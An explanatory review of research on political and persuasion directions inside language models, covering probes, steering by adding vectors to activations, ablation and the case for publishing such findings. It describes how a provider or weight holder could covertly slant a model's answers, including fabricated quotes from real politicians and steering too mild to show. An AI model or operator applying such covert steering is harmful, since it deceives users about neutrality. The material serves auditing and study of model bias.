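# Political and persuasion directions in language models: covert steering and the case for publishing

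## What a located direction is and why it can both monitor and steer

A political direction is a pattern in the internal numbers of a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that varies with how far left or right a text leans. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found such patterns in three small models, and Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, found one in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Researchers have also looked for directions that track persuasion, which here means text that argues for a position, whether or not it changes a reader's mind.

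An auditor could use such a direction to detect slant, a systematic tilt of a model's answers towards one political side. Whoever runs the model could also use it to add slant secretly. Before publishing, a team that finds one must therefore work out what people could do with it, what it reveals about the model, and how much to release: the finding alone, the code and data, or the direction itself as a list of numbers. Anyone judging an audit needs much of the same knowledge, because the audit's verdict may rest on a score along such a direction.

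### From activations to directions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two updates to the list, one that brings in information from other tokens and one that transforms what the list already holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the running total as a shared channel that each layer reads from and writes to. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has 32 layers, and each activation is 4,096 numbers long. Because layers add to the total rather than overwriting it, a change made halfway up the stack normally carries through to the top, where the model picks its next token.

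Usually, no single one of those 4,096 numbers stands for politics. Models seem to hold more concepts than they have numbers, which is possible if each concept has its own direction across many numbers, nearly at right angles to the others. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this packing, called superposition, as the reason a single unit inside a model may respond to several unrelated concepts.

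The search for directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, that the length of an activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and that adding more of the direction changes the model's behaviour to match. The strong form of the hypothesis covers every concept, while the weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak form and many counterexamples to the strong one, and treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. A team therefore has to check whether political stance is linear in its model.

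There are three common ways to find a candidate direction:

- A **linear probe** is a simple classifier or regression. Researchers feed the model texts with known labels, record the activations h, and fit a list of weights θ so that θ·h (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up) predicts the label. The weights are the direction. Kim and colleagues used lawmakers' voting records as labels, while Tam used the party of the politician who wrote a tweet.
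- A **difference-of-means direction** needs no fitting. Researchers average the activations for texts of one kind, average them for texts of the opposite kind, and subtract.
- A **sparse autoencoder** needs no labels. It is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where every feature has its own direction. Tam's had 32,768 features, of which at most 64 could be active at once. A person then looks at the texts that activate a feature most and gives it a name.

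These methods can give different results. A probe finds whatever best separates the labels, which can include things that only correlate with the concept. A sparse autoencoder may split the concept across several features or miss part of it. A feature's name is a person's interpretation of some examples, and Barez and colleagues warn that a feature with a coherent name may not affect the model's later computation.

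### Three operations on one vector

Once a team has a direction, it can scale it to length 1 to get a unit vector v. Three short formulas cover nearly every use of v. They work the same way on two numbers as on 4,096, so the example here uses an activation h = (2, 1), a direction v = (1, 0) and a strength α = 3, with positive values meaning right-leaning.

| Operation | Formula | Result | Reading along v afterwards |
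|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | h·v | 2 | 2 |
| Amplification | h + αv | (5, 1) | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | (0, 1) | 0 |

Reading multiplies 2 by 1 and 1 by 0 and adds the results, which gives 2. Amplification moves the activation three units further along v, and ablation removes only the part along v. The second number, which represents everything about the text other than its politics, stays at 1 in each case. With α = −3, the amplification formula gives (−1, 1), so the activation crosses to the left-leaning side.

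Amplification and ablation both steer a model by changing its activations while it generates text. The same v that a monitor uses in its one multiplication also lets someone slant the model's output, once they pick a value for α. The monitor's reading helps them too, since it shows how far an activation has moved. Kim and colleagues used one set of numbers for both purposes. They scored a model's essays token by token with the weights of their probes, then added those weights, suitably scaled, to the model's activations to shift its stance. Anyone who publishes the weights of a working monitor has usually also published a candidate for steering.

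A located direction is only a candidate, because the best vector for reading a concept can differ from the best vector for changing it. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish the two and prove how they relate in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. A vector that changes one concept and leaves the others alone must have a dot product of zero with the reading vector of every concept that can vary independently of it.

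Suppose that in the toy example a second vector, u = (0.6, 0.8), reads how formal a text is. The original h has a formality reading of 2.0. Amplifying along v raises it to 3.8, so the text becomes more formal as well as more right-wing. Steering along (0.8, −0.6) instead, again with α = 3, gives (4.4, −0.8), which raises the political reading from 2 to 4.4 and leaves formality at 2.0. Park and colleagues show that reading and steering vectors coincide if angles are measured so that independent concepts are at right angles to each other, which ordinary geometry does not guarantee.

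Their theorems concern two-way concepts that show in a single word, such as "king" against "queen", and political stance fits that description less neatly. The practical lesson still applies, because steering with a probe's direction may have side effects, and those side effects may reveal the steering. They are no reason to think that the direction is harmless.

### Why a good probe is not enough

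A probe can predict political stance almost perfectly from activations that don't affect what the model writes. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) notes that early researchers largely assumed a model uses the information a probe finds.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a small network that adds three numbers. Inside, it computes the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, these values are 5, 9 and 4. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the network returns 9 and the other two values have no effect. A probe on the first value recovers the sum of the first two inputs without error, but changing that value from 5 to 500 would still leave the output at 9.

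In real models, a probe can also pick up features that correlate with its target. Park and colleagues point out that if French texts were mostly about men, a probe for French could pick up maleness too. Similarly, a probe for party could pick up the topics or place names that one party's politicians mention more often. Researchers can guard against one kind of error by training a second probe on randomly shuffled labels. If the second probe scores nearly as well, the first probe's score shows little about the model. But this control cannot detect when the model contains the information without using it.

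Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model from Google. They instructed the model to answer factual questions wrongly and took an existing probe that reads truth from its activations. Using a sparse autoencoder, they ranked features in two ways: by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to it. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings, far more than chance would give but a small minority. Then they removed features and counted changed answers:

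- Features high in both rankings: 13% to 27% of answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed.
- Features high only in the probe's ranking: 6%.
- Random features: 1%.

The probe's own reading showed the opposite pattern, shifting by a relative 0.24 when the probe-only features were removed and by 0.05 when the shared ones were. A monitor's reading can therefore change a lot while the answers hardly change, or vice versa. This result comes from one model with a one-word task, and the probe's direction as a whole was already known to affect behaviour. Tiwari and colleagues add that the probe's weights do not reveal which part of the direction is responsible for that effect. Ablation may also fail to "neutralise" a model. Removing the shared features pushed answers towards "False" (86 flips in that direction against 4 in the other, on 800 statements) and did not make them more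 accurate.

The standard advice, given in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), is therefore to use probes to generate hypotheses and interventions to confirm them. To test a political direction v, the team steers along it with positive and negative α, checks that the answers move left and right as predicted, repeats the test with random vectors of the same length, and makes sure that the text remains coherent. If the answers follow the sign of α and the random vectors have no comparable effect, then v influences what the model writes.

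Ablation and amplification have limits as tests. If ablating v changes nothing, the model may hold the same information somewhere else. If amplifying v changes the answers, it may do so through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, a possibility that Barez and colleagues raise for steering in general. A successful experiment therefore shows that v *can* change the answers, but not that the model's ordinary slant comes from v.

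For someone estimating misuse, the main question is whether a direction can move the model's answers, since one that can't is of little use to a person who wants slant. An auditor can sometimes use a direction for detection without knowing whether it affects the answers. Barez and colleagues describe a linear detector that picked out the inputs on which a deliberately sabotaged model would misbehave, with a score above 0.99 where 1 is perfect. Nobody needed to know whether the model used that direction. But the sabotage had left such a large mark that many directions would have separated these inputs from the others, and there is no reason to expect a mild political slant to be as easy to detect.

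The steering experiment that makes a monitor credible also shows that the direction can slant the model.

### Dual use, covertness and who has access

A finding is dual-use when the same knowledge can be used for protection and harm. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" and observe that steering vectors can induce harmful behaviour as easily as they suppress it. In their ethics statement, Kim and colleagues name AI product providers, alongside malicious actors, among those who might use such methods to deliver deliberately biased answers. They still released their code and data, arguing that open research lets others study the technology and monitor its effects.

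Slant is covert when the provider hasn't disclosed it to the people who read the answers. A company that sells a chatbot with an advertised "conservative voice" setting is steering openly. If the company used the same v and α but presented the answers as neutral, it would be steering covertly.

Who can do any of this depends on access, and three levels matter.

**A user who sends prompts** sees only text. Prompts change the model's activations, but the user cannot add a chosen vector to those activations or compute h·v. The people whom covert slant would reach therefore cannot run the monitor. Tam also observes that the mechanism is invisible to everyday users, and notes that finding it took the full apparatus of interpretability research on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

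**Anyone who holds the weights**, including academics, auditors and hobbyists, can perform all three operations on their own copy. Many of them can get the necessary hardware. Tam ran every experiment on a single graphics processor, although settling on the method took more than 1,000 hours of processor time. Steering a private copy affects other people only once they read its output.

A provider that controls the serving stack, the software that runs a model and delivers its answers, can steer those answers for all users or only some. If the model is closed, outsiders cannot inspect its activations unless the provider lets them. A firm that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded open-weight model has the same control, even if it did no training itself.

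Only weight holders and providers can steer activations directly, so the effect of publishing a vector depends on whether the model's weights are open. A vector is specific to the model in which researchers found it. Barez and colleagues note that an intervention may not transfer from one model to another, and that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training degrades at a different stage. Publishing a vector for an open-weight model gives a ready-made tool to everyone with a copy of the model. For a closed model, the vector is directly useful only to the provider and anyone it allows to steer activations. The method for finding a vector (which texts to collect, which layers to try, how to test the result) transfers much better, and both auditors and would-be manipulators can use it on models that do not exist yet.

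## Establishing that a political direction is real and what amplifying it does

Anyone who reports a political direction makes two claims: that the direction tracks politics rather than something that merely accompanies it, and that pushing activations along it changes what the model writes. Six checks test them:

- The direction predicts labels for people or texts that the team did not use to find it.
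- It works on a new task, for instance on news outlets when it came from lawmakers.
- It clearly beats a control, such as a probe fitted to shuffled labels.
- It passes the steering test: answers follow the sign of the strength, and random vectors have no comparable effect.
- Raters who don't know which way the team steered can measure how far the answers moved, over a fixed set of prompts.
- The steered text still makes sense.

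Kim, Evans and Schein come closest to passing all six. Tam has the most striking examples and the thinnest measurements.

### Reading ideology from lawmakers' names

Kim and colleagues took their labels from DW-NOMINATE, a score that political scientists compute from roll-call votes in the US Congress. It places lawmakers closer together the more often they vote alike, and its main dimension runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). The data covered 552 people from the Congress of 2019 to 2021, including the president, non-voting delegates and replacements. The researchers asked the model for a statement by each person, supplied the first words of the answer, up to "said that", and recorded the activations at that point, before the model had written anything.

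The three models were Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B Instruct and Vicuna 7B. Each has 32 layers, and each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each of the 1,024 heads in a model using half of the lawmakers, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts lawmakers in exactly the order of their voting scores and near 0 if its order is arbitrary. The best heads reached 0.854, 0.846 and 0.861. Non-linear probes did about as well (0.855, 0.838 and 0.872), so a linear probe seems to capture nearly everything a small non-linear one could find. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the lawmakers, the correlation fell to about 0.15, roughly what the best of 1,024 probes would reach by chance.

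The information is there, but much of a correlation of 0.85 could come from party labels, because the two parties in Congress now hardly overlap in how they vote. With two equal parties and no overlap, a probe that picked up only each lawmaker's party and ordered the members within each party at random would reach a correlation of 0.75.

A stricter control points the same way. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment and added a task with no politics in it: the model had to reverse the letters of the lawmaker's name. Nourji also tried 695 members of the European Parliament, with scores that political scientists had computed from their votes in a similar way. These are the correlations for the best head in each model:

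| Whose ideology, and what the prompt asked for | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| US lawmakers, a statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US lawmakers, their name backwards | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Members of the European Parliament, a statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

To a large extent, these probes pick up what the model knows about famous people, since most of the signal remains when the model only has to spell a name backwards. The shuffled-label control cannot detect this, because shuffling also breaks the link between a name and its politics. The political prompt does add something, though. When attention heads are ranked by how well they predict ideology, the rankings for Congress and the European Parliament correlate at 0.85 to 0.92, but they correlate with the ranking from the name-reversal task at only 0.48 to 0.62.

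To address the worry about memorised scores, Kim and colleagues applied the probes fitted to lawmakers, without refitting them, to 400 US news outlets. The correlations with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose politically balanced panels rate articles from left to right, were 0.798, 0.764 and 0.720. This is a real transfer, since news outlets don't cast votes, but the probes were again both fitted and tested on names. To test them on text without names, Kim and colleagues scored essays on immigration or abortion token by token. The examples look sensible (a phrase about immigration causing problems is scored as conservative), but they left systematic evaluation for later.

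Outside the United States, the results vary by country. Across 411 parties, the probes for Llama 2 reached a correlation of 0.531. The correlation was much higher in New Zealand (0.920), Australia (0.916) and Canada (0.883), but in some countries it was negative, meaning the probe tended to rank parties backwards. Probes for US lawmakers from the same years scored between 0.80 and 0.87, so the age of the data, which covers 1999 to 2004, does not explain Nourji's low European figures. One possible cause is that there is less English text about European politicians. A team that finds a direction with American labels needs new evidence before using it to audit answers about another country's politics, such as Turkey's.

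### Steering essays left and right

To test causation, Kim and colleagues steered the most predictive heads at every token the model generated. They tried seven strengths from −30 to 30, where negative values should push left, and six head counts from 16 to 96. The prompts asked for a statement on one of nine issues, including abortion, gun control and free speech. Across three models, these combinations produced 1,134 essays.

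GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, rated the ideology of each essay on a seven-point scale. To check these ratings, ten Americans (three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans) rated 21 of Llama 2's essays. GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the human raters' averages, at 0.91 where 1 is perfect agreement. The sample is small and comes from one model, but the raters included people from both parties.

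When the researchers steered 64 or more heads, steering strength and rated slant correlated at 0.607 in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in ratings associated with strength, which is about 37% in Llama 2 and about 15% in the other two models. The trend is clear over many essays, but the rating of any single essay may fall almost anywhere on the seven-point scale. The correlations also don't measure the size of the shift. For estimating harm, it would be more useful to know how many points the average essay moves at a given strength and how many essays change stance.

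Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and worst on issues such as free speech and trust in science. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because opinions on the first two vary more. Steering also worked on two events that happened after Llama 2's training data ends, a nuclear energy law and the 2023 strike at American car makers, when the researchers supplied a neutral summary of each. Steering strength correlated with the slant of the output at 0.479 and 0.470. Without steering, Llama 2 recited the facts of the strike, but when steered right it wrote a single sentence calling the strike unnecessary.

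That example also shows a side effect. On gun control and climate change, leftward steering produced much longer essays than rightward steering. Another essay on same-sex marriage, steered right, was fluent sentence by sentence but contradicted itself. It began by affirming that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, then defined marriage as between a man and a woman. At strengths beyond 30 in either direction, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of the essays coherent in all three models, and one of Mistral's essays kept repeating the same clause about being unable to work. A careless operator could therefore reveal the steering by setting the strength too high.

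Kim and colleagues report no steering with random vectors, so their fourth check is incomplete, but their comparison of layers is a partial substitute. Steering earlier heads in Llama 2 affected the slant of its essays (a correlation of 0.540), while steering heads from layer 22 onwards had no visible effect (−0.022), even though heads in the later layers also predict ideology well. If any large disturbance were enough to push essays left or right, steering the later heads might have done so too. But it may have had no effect because too little computation follows those layers. Steering with a random vector in the early layers would settle whether any large disturbance is enough, and it would take very little compute.

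### Tweets, reversals and invented quotations

In a June 2026 paper, Tam studied Llama 3.1 8B Instruct using 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from 2016 to 2023. When asked directly for the party of a tweet's author, the model answered correctly 64.4% of the time. Probes on its activations did far better. Tam measured them by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC rises from near 0.5 in the first layers to 0.92 at layer 14, then levels off.

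At layer 18, which Tam chose for steering, the AUC is 0.945. The better figure to quote is the cross-validated AUC of 0.935, which comes from tweets outside the fitting set. Even that may be too high, because Tam describes no split by politician. If tweets from the same person were in both the fitting and test sets, the probe could have scored higher by learning individual politicians' habits.

A difference of means at the same layer reaches only 0.715. Tam concludes that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because a fitted probe can discount activation values that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means cannot do. A gap in how well the two methods read partisanship does not show that the difference of means would be a worse steering vector, and Tam did not compare the two for steering.

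The sparse autoencoder partly shows what the direction contains. Of the ten features that counted most towards predicting party at layer 18, five had recognisable political content and responded almost only to one party's tweets. One of these responded to Republican complaints about the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and another to Democratic messages about voting rights. A sixth feature responded to heated language from both parties. So the direction seems to mix the parties' positions with their favourite topics, which affects what amplifying it does.

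Tam steered the model on 150 prompts, most of them the start of a sentence about a contested issue. The push was 15% to 30% of the activation's length, which is a lot for a single direction. If an activation's length were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, each direction would hold about 1.6% of it, and the push would be roughly ten to twenty times that. Real activations are far from even, so this comparison is rough, but it shows why one would want to test an equally large push in a random direction.

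Tam sorts the results into three kinds. Some answers reversed their stance. The model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when steered left, and predicted a nightmare for taxpayers when steered right. Others kept a similar position but changed their register (their style and choice of authorities). The third and most worrying kind contained quotations for which Tam could find no source. At the weakest setting, the rightward answer on Medicare quoted Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman at the time of the tweets, giving a specific figure for a tax increase. The model also attributed unsourced quotations to Barack Obama and to well-known doctors. Readers can easily recognise a reversed opinion as an opinion, but a made-up quotation from a real politician looks like a fact, and to check it they would have to search for a statement that does not exist.

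Steering also changed the model's answers to some questions with no overt politics. Asked for the best places in the US to move to, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered left, and Oklahoma City, Omaha, Des Moines, Kansas City and Tulsa when steered right. Its answers about the American Dream also drew on different authors and values depending on the direction. In Tam's judgement, answers about cars and home energy did not change politically. An auditor who asked only about policy would miss the slanted advice on where to live.

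Tam reports no success rates over the 150 prompts, so readers cannot tell whether the answers shifted as predicted on 140 of them or on 40. Tam also reports no blind ratings, so the judgement that an answer has moved left rests on someone who already knew which way the model was steered. The paper reports no random-direction control, and its examples come without unsteered answers for comparison. The invented quotations could therefore result from large disturbances in general, or from a small model completing half a sentence in the style of a news site. One of the ablated answers, in which the model was supposed to be less partisan, also had an invented byline.

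The printed examples are mixed. On three of the five overtly political prompts, the answers shift as the sign predicts. The model opposes repealing Obamacare whichever way it is steered. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, it has Obama calling the idea a grave threat when steered left, and argues that a court of thirteen would be constitutional when steered right. Steering very probably has some effect in Llama 3.1, because Kim and colleagues' graded results fit well with the clearest of Tam's examples. But Tam's paper doesn't provide enough evidence to estimate the size of that effect, or to justify citing "reliable" stance reversal in a decision about publication.

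### Why ablation did not make the model neutral

If a direction accounted for all of a model's partisanship, removing it should leave the model neutral. Tam's results were mixed. With the direction ablated, the model produced a plain biography of Bernie Sanders, covering his Senate seat, 2020 presidential run and long service as an independent, and a balanced answer on raising the minimum wage. But its answer on Medicare for All used a conservative framing, describing the policy as a step back for patient care, and Tam found that left-leaning framings survived in its answers on Obamacare and the Supreme Court.

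Tam suggests that the model may lean left throughout its weights, so that no single direction holds the bias. Tam also suggests that partisanship may occupy several dimensions, with the probe finding only the largest, or that later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed at layer 18. A general leftward lean cannot by itself explain the conservative answer on Medicare, but either of the other explanations could.

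Ablation may also shift the slant because it sets the activation's reading to zero, which need not be the political centre. If Democratic texts average a reading of 1 and Republican texts average 3, the midpoint is 2, and ablation puts every text to the left of the average Democratic one. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this problem arises in practice. When they asked their models for essays in neutral wording, the probes' average readings were slightly on the conservative side of zero (0.143 for Mistral, about 0.05 for the others). GPT-4o's ratings of a different set of unsteered essays by the same models leaned liberal. The prompts differed, so this doesn't prove that either measure is wrong, but a zero on the probe can't be assumed to mean "no slant" without checking it against people's ratings.

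A better test of neutralisation would move each activation to a measured midpoint and then ask readers from both parties to judge the answers. Until someone does that, an auditor who reads "we ablated the political direction" learns what was done to a vector but little about the answers.

### The same vectors in other languages

People would use a steered chatbot in many languages, so it matters whether one vector works in all of them. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) built difference-of-means vectors for Llama 3.1 8B from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They steered 256 of the model's 1,024 heads while it answered the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places a respondent on an economic left–right scale and a social libertarian–authoritarian one. In English, the answers moved towards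 the intended side under all 11 wordings of the instruction. The same English vectors also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

Steering produced far more useless answers, meaning refusals and irrelevant replies, in some languages than in others. In English, the average count stayed below 1.5 at every steering strength. At the middle strength, leftward steering in Turkish raised it from 0.6 to 32.8, and rightward steering in Romanian raised it from 2.9 to 25.6. In Slovenian, it hardly rose at that strength. Nobody knows why, though Gurgurov and colleagues suspect differences in how much training data each language had. If half the questionnaire goes unanswered, its coordinates are weak evidence of what the model would write to a Turkish user. A jump in refusals is also a sign that something is wrong.

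The questionnaire is also an unreliable measure. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, a September 2026 study of eight open-weight models in 14 languages, found that wording, language and answer format can all change a model's coordinates. Language was among the largest influences, especially on the economic scale, which uses few questions.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) also varied how far each model was compressed to save memory, which mattered much less. A steering result on the Political Compass Test is therefore meaningful only if the shift is clearly larger than a change of wording or language would produce. Gurgurov and colleagues partly address this by using 11 wordings. Their results still come from forced choices, so they don't show whether a model that picks "agree" more often would also write different essays.

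### The same vectors on other tasks

Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to three new tasks: labelling the bias of a statement, choosing a presidential candidate and rewriting a text neutrally. If a direction represents ideology in general, steering along it should have consistent effects on all three.

For the labelling task, GPT-4o mini wrote 240 policy statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers. Zhang steered each model at seven strengths and asked it whether each statement leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 labelled most statements conservative when steered left and the same statements liberal when steered right, as if its own position had become the centre. The table gives the correlation between steering strength and average label. A negative number means leftward steering produced more "conservative" labels.

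| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is computed from only seven averages. With so few points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the changes of sign within Llama 3.1 and Qwen may be noise. The difference between Llama 3.1 and the other two models is harder to dismiss. Steering Llama 3.1 left made it call more statements liberal, the opposite of what happened in Llama 2. Someone who chose a vector's sign on one model and assumed the next would respond the same way could get the reverse of what they wanted.

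Steering mostly failed to change how the models voted. When told to answer as a liberal, all three models chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at nearly every steering strength. When told to answer as a conservative, Llama 3.1 moved in the expected direction, Qwen barely moved, and Llama 2 became more likely to choose Biden when steered right. Zhang left the strongest settings out of this test because they often produced unreadable text.

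The rewriting task is the closest to covert slant. Zhang asked Llama 2 to make the 240 statements neutral, which it did well without steering. When steered left, it added phrases such as "systemic oppression" to a statement about transgender rights that had contained no such language, and GPT-5's ratings of the rewrites shifted left overall. The ratings shifted right under rightward steering, though the example Zhang prints for that direction becomes incoherent. An explicit request for neutrality did not cancel the steering, so a user who asks a slanted chatbot for a neutral version could receive a slanted one presented as neutral.

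### Why steering is unreliable, and whether it can reduce bias

*Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, a master's thesis by the same author (Zhang, 2026), discusses the left–right differences at greater length. It suggests that choosing a candidate depends on things other than ideology, such as what the model has learned about the candidates. It also suggests that an instruction to answer as a liberal already fixes the model's internal state so firmly that a steering vector has little left to change. The thesis cites Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that explicit instructions can make probes respond to the frame a user has set up rather than to outside facts. If that holds generally, the meaning of a direction can change during a conversation, and a vector tested on opening questions may have a different effect twenty messages later.

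Zhang's third suggestion is that rewarding models for answers people prefer may have given them a default that sounds mildly liberal, so that a hard push to the right triggers a correction towards it. This is plausible but untested. These experiments would give the same results if any strong disturbance sent a model back to its most common answer. The random-direction control would distinguish between the two explanations.

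The thesis also concedes that the direction probably mixes ideology with party and with recognition of politicians, which fits Nourji's name-reversal result. Zhang sees a positive side to this, because a direction found from names still affects how models judge statements and even tracks images. In a model that handles pictures, readings along the text direction correlated at 0.54 with the voting scores of the politicians in 550 official portraits. The model may store ideology, party and recognition of politicians together. But it may also recognise the faces, as Zhang acknowledges, in which case the portraits add little to the evidence from names.

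The same vectors might also make models less slanted. Gurgurov and colleagues recommend their method for that purpose and warn against using it covertly, but the evidence that it would work is thin so far. Zhang expected that gentle steering might help a model notice and remove bias, but the rewriting experiment used only strengths of −30, 0 and 30, and 0 (no steering) did best. Tam's ablations helped only sometimes. Vectors for more specific political concepts may do better. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such vectors in eight open models in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*. They report that the vectors separate concepts that a single axis mixes together, and that they still detect those concepts in texts unlike the ones used to find the vectors. The vectors also produced answers with a chosen political leaning, so greater precision would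 be as useful for adding slant as for removing it.

### How far the results carry to current frontier models

A team that looks for a political direction in a new model will probably find one. Researchers have read ideology from the activations of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models using different labels and methods, so the results don't depend on a quirk of one company's training. There is less varied evidence on whether steering works. Kim and colleagues, Tam, Gurgurov and colleagues, and Zhang all steered text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, none newer than 2024, and mostly had them write short answers about American politics.

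Larger models could be harder or easier to steer covertly. Tam warns that they may spread the same concept over several layers or resist steering. But they may also stay coherent under steering strong enough to make Mistral 7B repeat itself, which would make slant harder to spot. Gurgurov and colleagues evaluated models of up to 70 billion parameters without steering them, and found that larger ones leaned more consistently towards the libertarian left and differed more between languages. These findings describe the models' answers and don't show how larger models represent politics internally.

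Models of the same size also differ. The correlation between steering strength and slant was one and a half times as high in Llama 2 as in Mistral, and in Llama 3.1 the sign reversed for a whole task. A correlation or a safe strength found in one model is therefore a poor guide to another. *Beyond the Surface* (Kabir, Esterling and Dong, 2025) measures such differences in their own right. It compares how easily two open models' political positions move, as part of what it calls ideological depth, meaning how robust and complex a model's internal political representations are.

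The missing evidence is easy to collect for a new open-weight model. It requires a few hundred prompts, random vectors of matching length, unsteered answers, and raters from both parties who don't know how each answer was produced. Outsiders can infer from the small models that covert steering is probably possible in a closed model, but they can't tell how strong it would be or how it would affect the rest of the text.

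## Testing whether persuasiveness can be amplified the same way

Most readers can tell whether an essay has moved left or right, so a team that steers a model politically can measure the result. Persuasion is harder to measure because the word can refer to a change in the listener, the technique, the speaker's aim or the power of the text, and a vector that tracks one of these may be useless for the others.

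### Four things a persuasion direction might track

Suppose a chatbot asks someone to give money to a charity. Researchers could look for a direction that varies with any of these:

| What the direction tracks | What a high reading means | What amplifying it might produce |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The listener has agreed to give | Text that sounds like someone agreeing |
| Strategy | The chatbot is appealing to emotion, say, and not to evidence | More emotional appeals, which may or may not work |
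| Attempt | The chatbot is arguing for a donation, not just describing the charity | More one-sided answers |
| Effect | This text makes people give more than other texts do | More donations |

The last column is guesswork, but it shows why the distinction matters for estimating misuse. A model pushed towards "the listener agreed" might just become more agreeable. A propagandist wants to change people's minds, and nobody can tell whether a text does that just by reading it, so labelling it requires asking people what they think before and after they see it.

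Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (*How Do LLMs Persuade?*, 2025) trained probes for the outcome and strategy of persuasion. Chang, Ho and colleagues (*Emergent Persuasion*, 2025) tried to steer models' attempts to persuade. The best measurements of persuasive effect come from work that used training and prompts instead of steering, especially Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025).

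### Reading persuasion from a transcript

Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4o write conversations between a persuader and a listener, about 100 for each label, and ran them through Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They fitted linear probes to its activations at layer 26. One probe predicted whether the listener was persuaded, another sorted the persuader's strategy into appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, and five more estimated the listener's personality. Because Llama only read these conversations, the probes show how a model represents persuasion between others and don't show its activations when it argues for something itself. An auditor could still find the probes useful, because they would also work on transcripts from a closed model.

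The researchers tested the outcome probe on two sets of conversations. GPT models wrote the conversations in DailyPersuasion. In PersuasionForGood, one person asks another to donate to Save the Children. On the synthetic conversations, the probe separated successes from failures perfectly (AUC of 1) by the second-last turn. On the human conversations, it performed best around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate, and then got worse.

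In one failed conversation, the listener refused, explaining that they chose their own charities, and the probe's estimated probability that persuasion had succeeded fell sharply. It rose again when the two people wished each other a good day. In other examples, deleting "No" or "Not" from a refusal raised the estimate a lot. The probe seems to respond largely to how agreeable the latest lines sound. Agreeable language often goes with a donation, but the probe would miss a listener who politely ends the chat and later votes differently.

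The human test also includes conversations written by GPT-4.1. Most conversations in both collections ended in success, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had the model write additional failures to balance the classes. If those failures read differently from real ones, the scores could be too high or too low.

Strategy is even harder to check. When GPT-4 and a human labelled the same conversations, their agreement was only 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jaipersaud and colleagues therefore compared the probe's average mix of strategies at each turn with the mix from GPT-4.1 Nano's labels. The probe came closer to that mix than Llama did when asked directly for the strategy. But two labellers can agree that 60% of persuaders appeal to their credibility at turn 9 and still disagree about which ones.

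Jaipersaud and colleagues did not steer with any of these vectors, and a direction that detects a trait well may not change the model's behavior when used for steering. If it does, it may still be mislabelled. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes vectors for five supposedly separate traits that all changed the same thing, how independently the model acts. A vector labelled "persuasion" might likewise control something broader, such as assertiveness.

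### When the model is the listener

*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) provides good causal evidence for one kind of persuasion feature, but that feature concerns how text persuades a model. The researchers gave models four-option factual questions that the models normally answered correctly, and added a passage arguing for a wrong option. For the questions where the answer switched, they reran the model with the passage in place, each time replacing one component's output with its output from a run without the passage.

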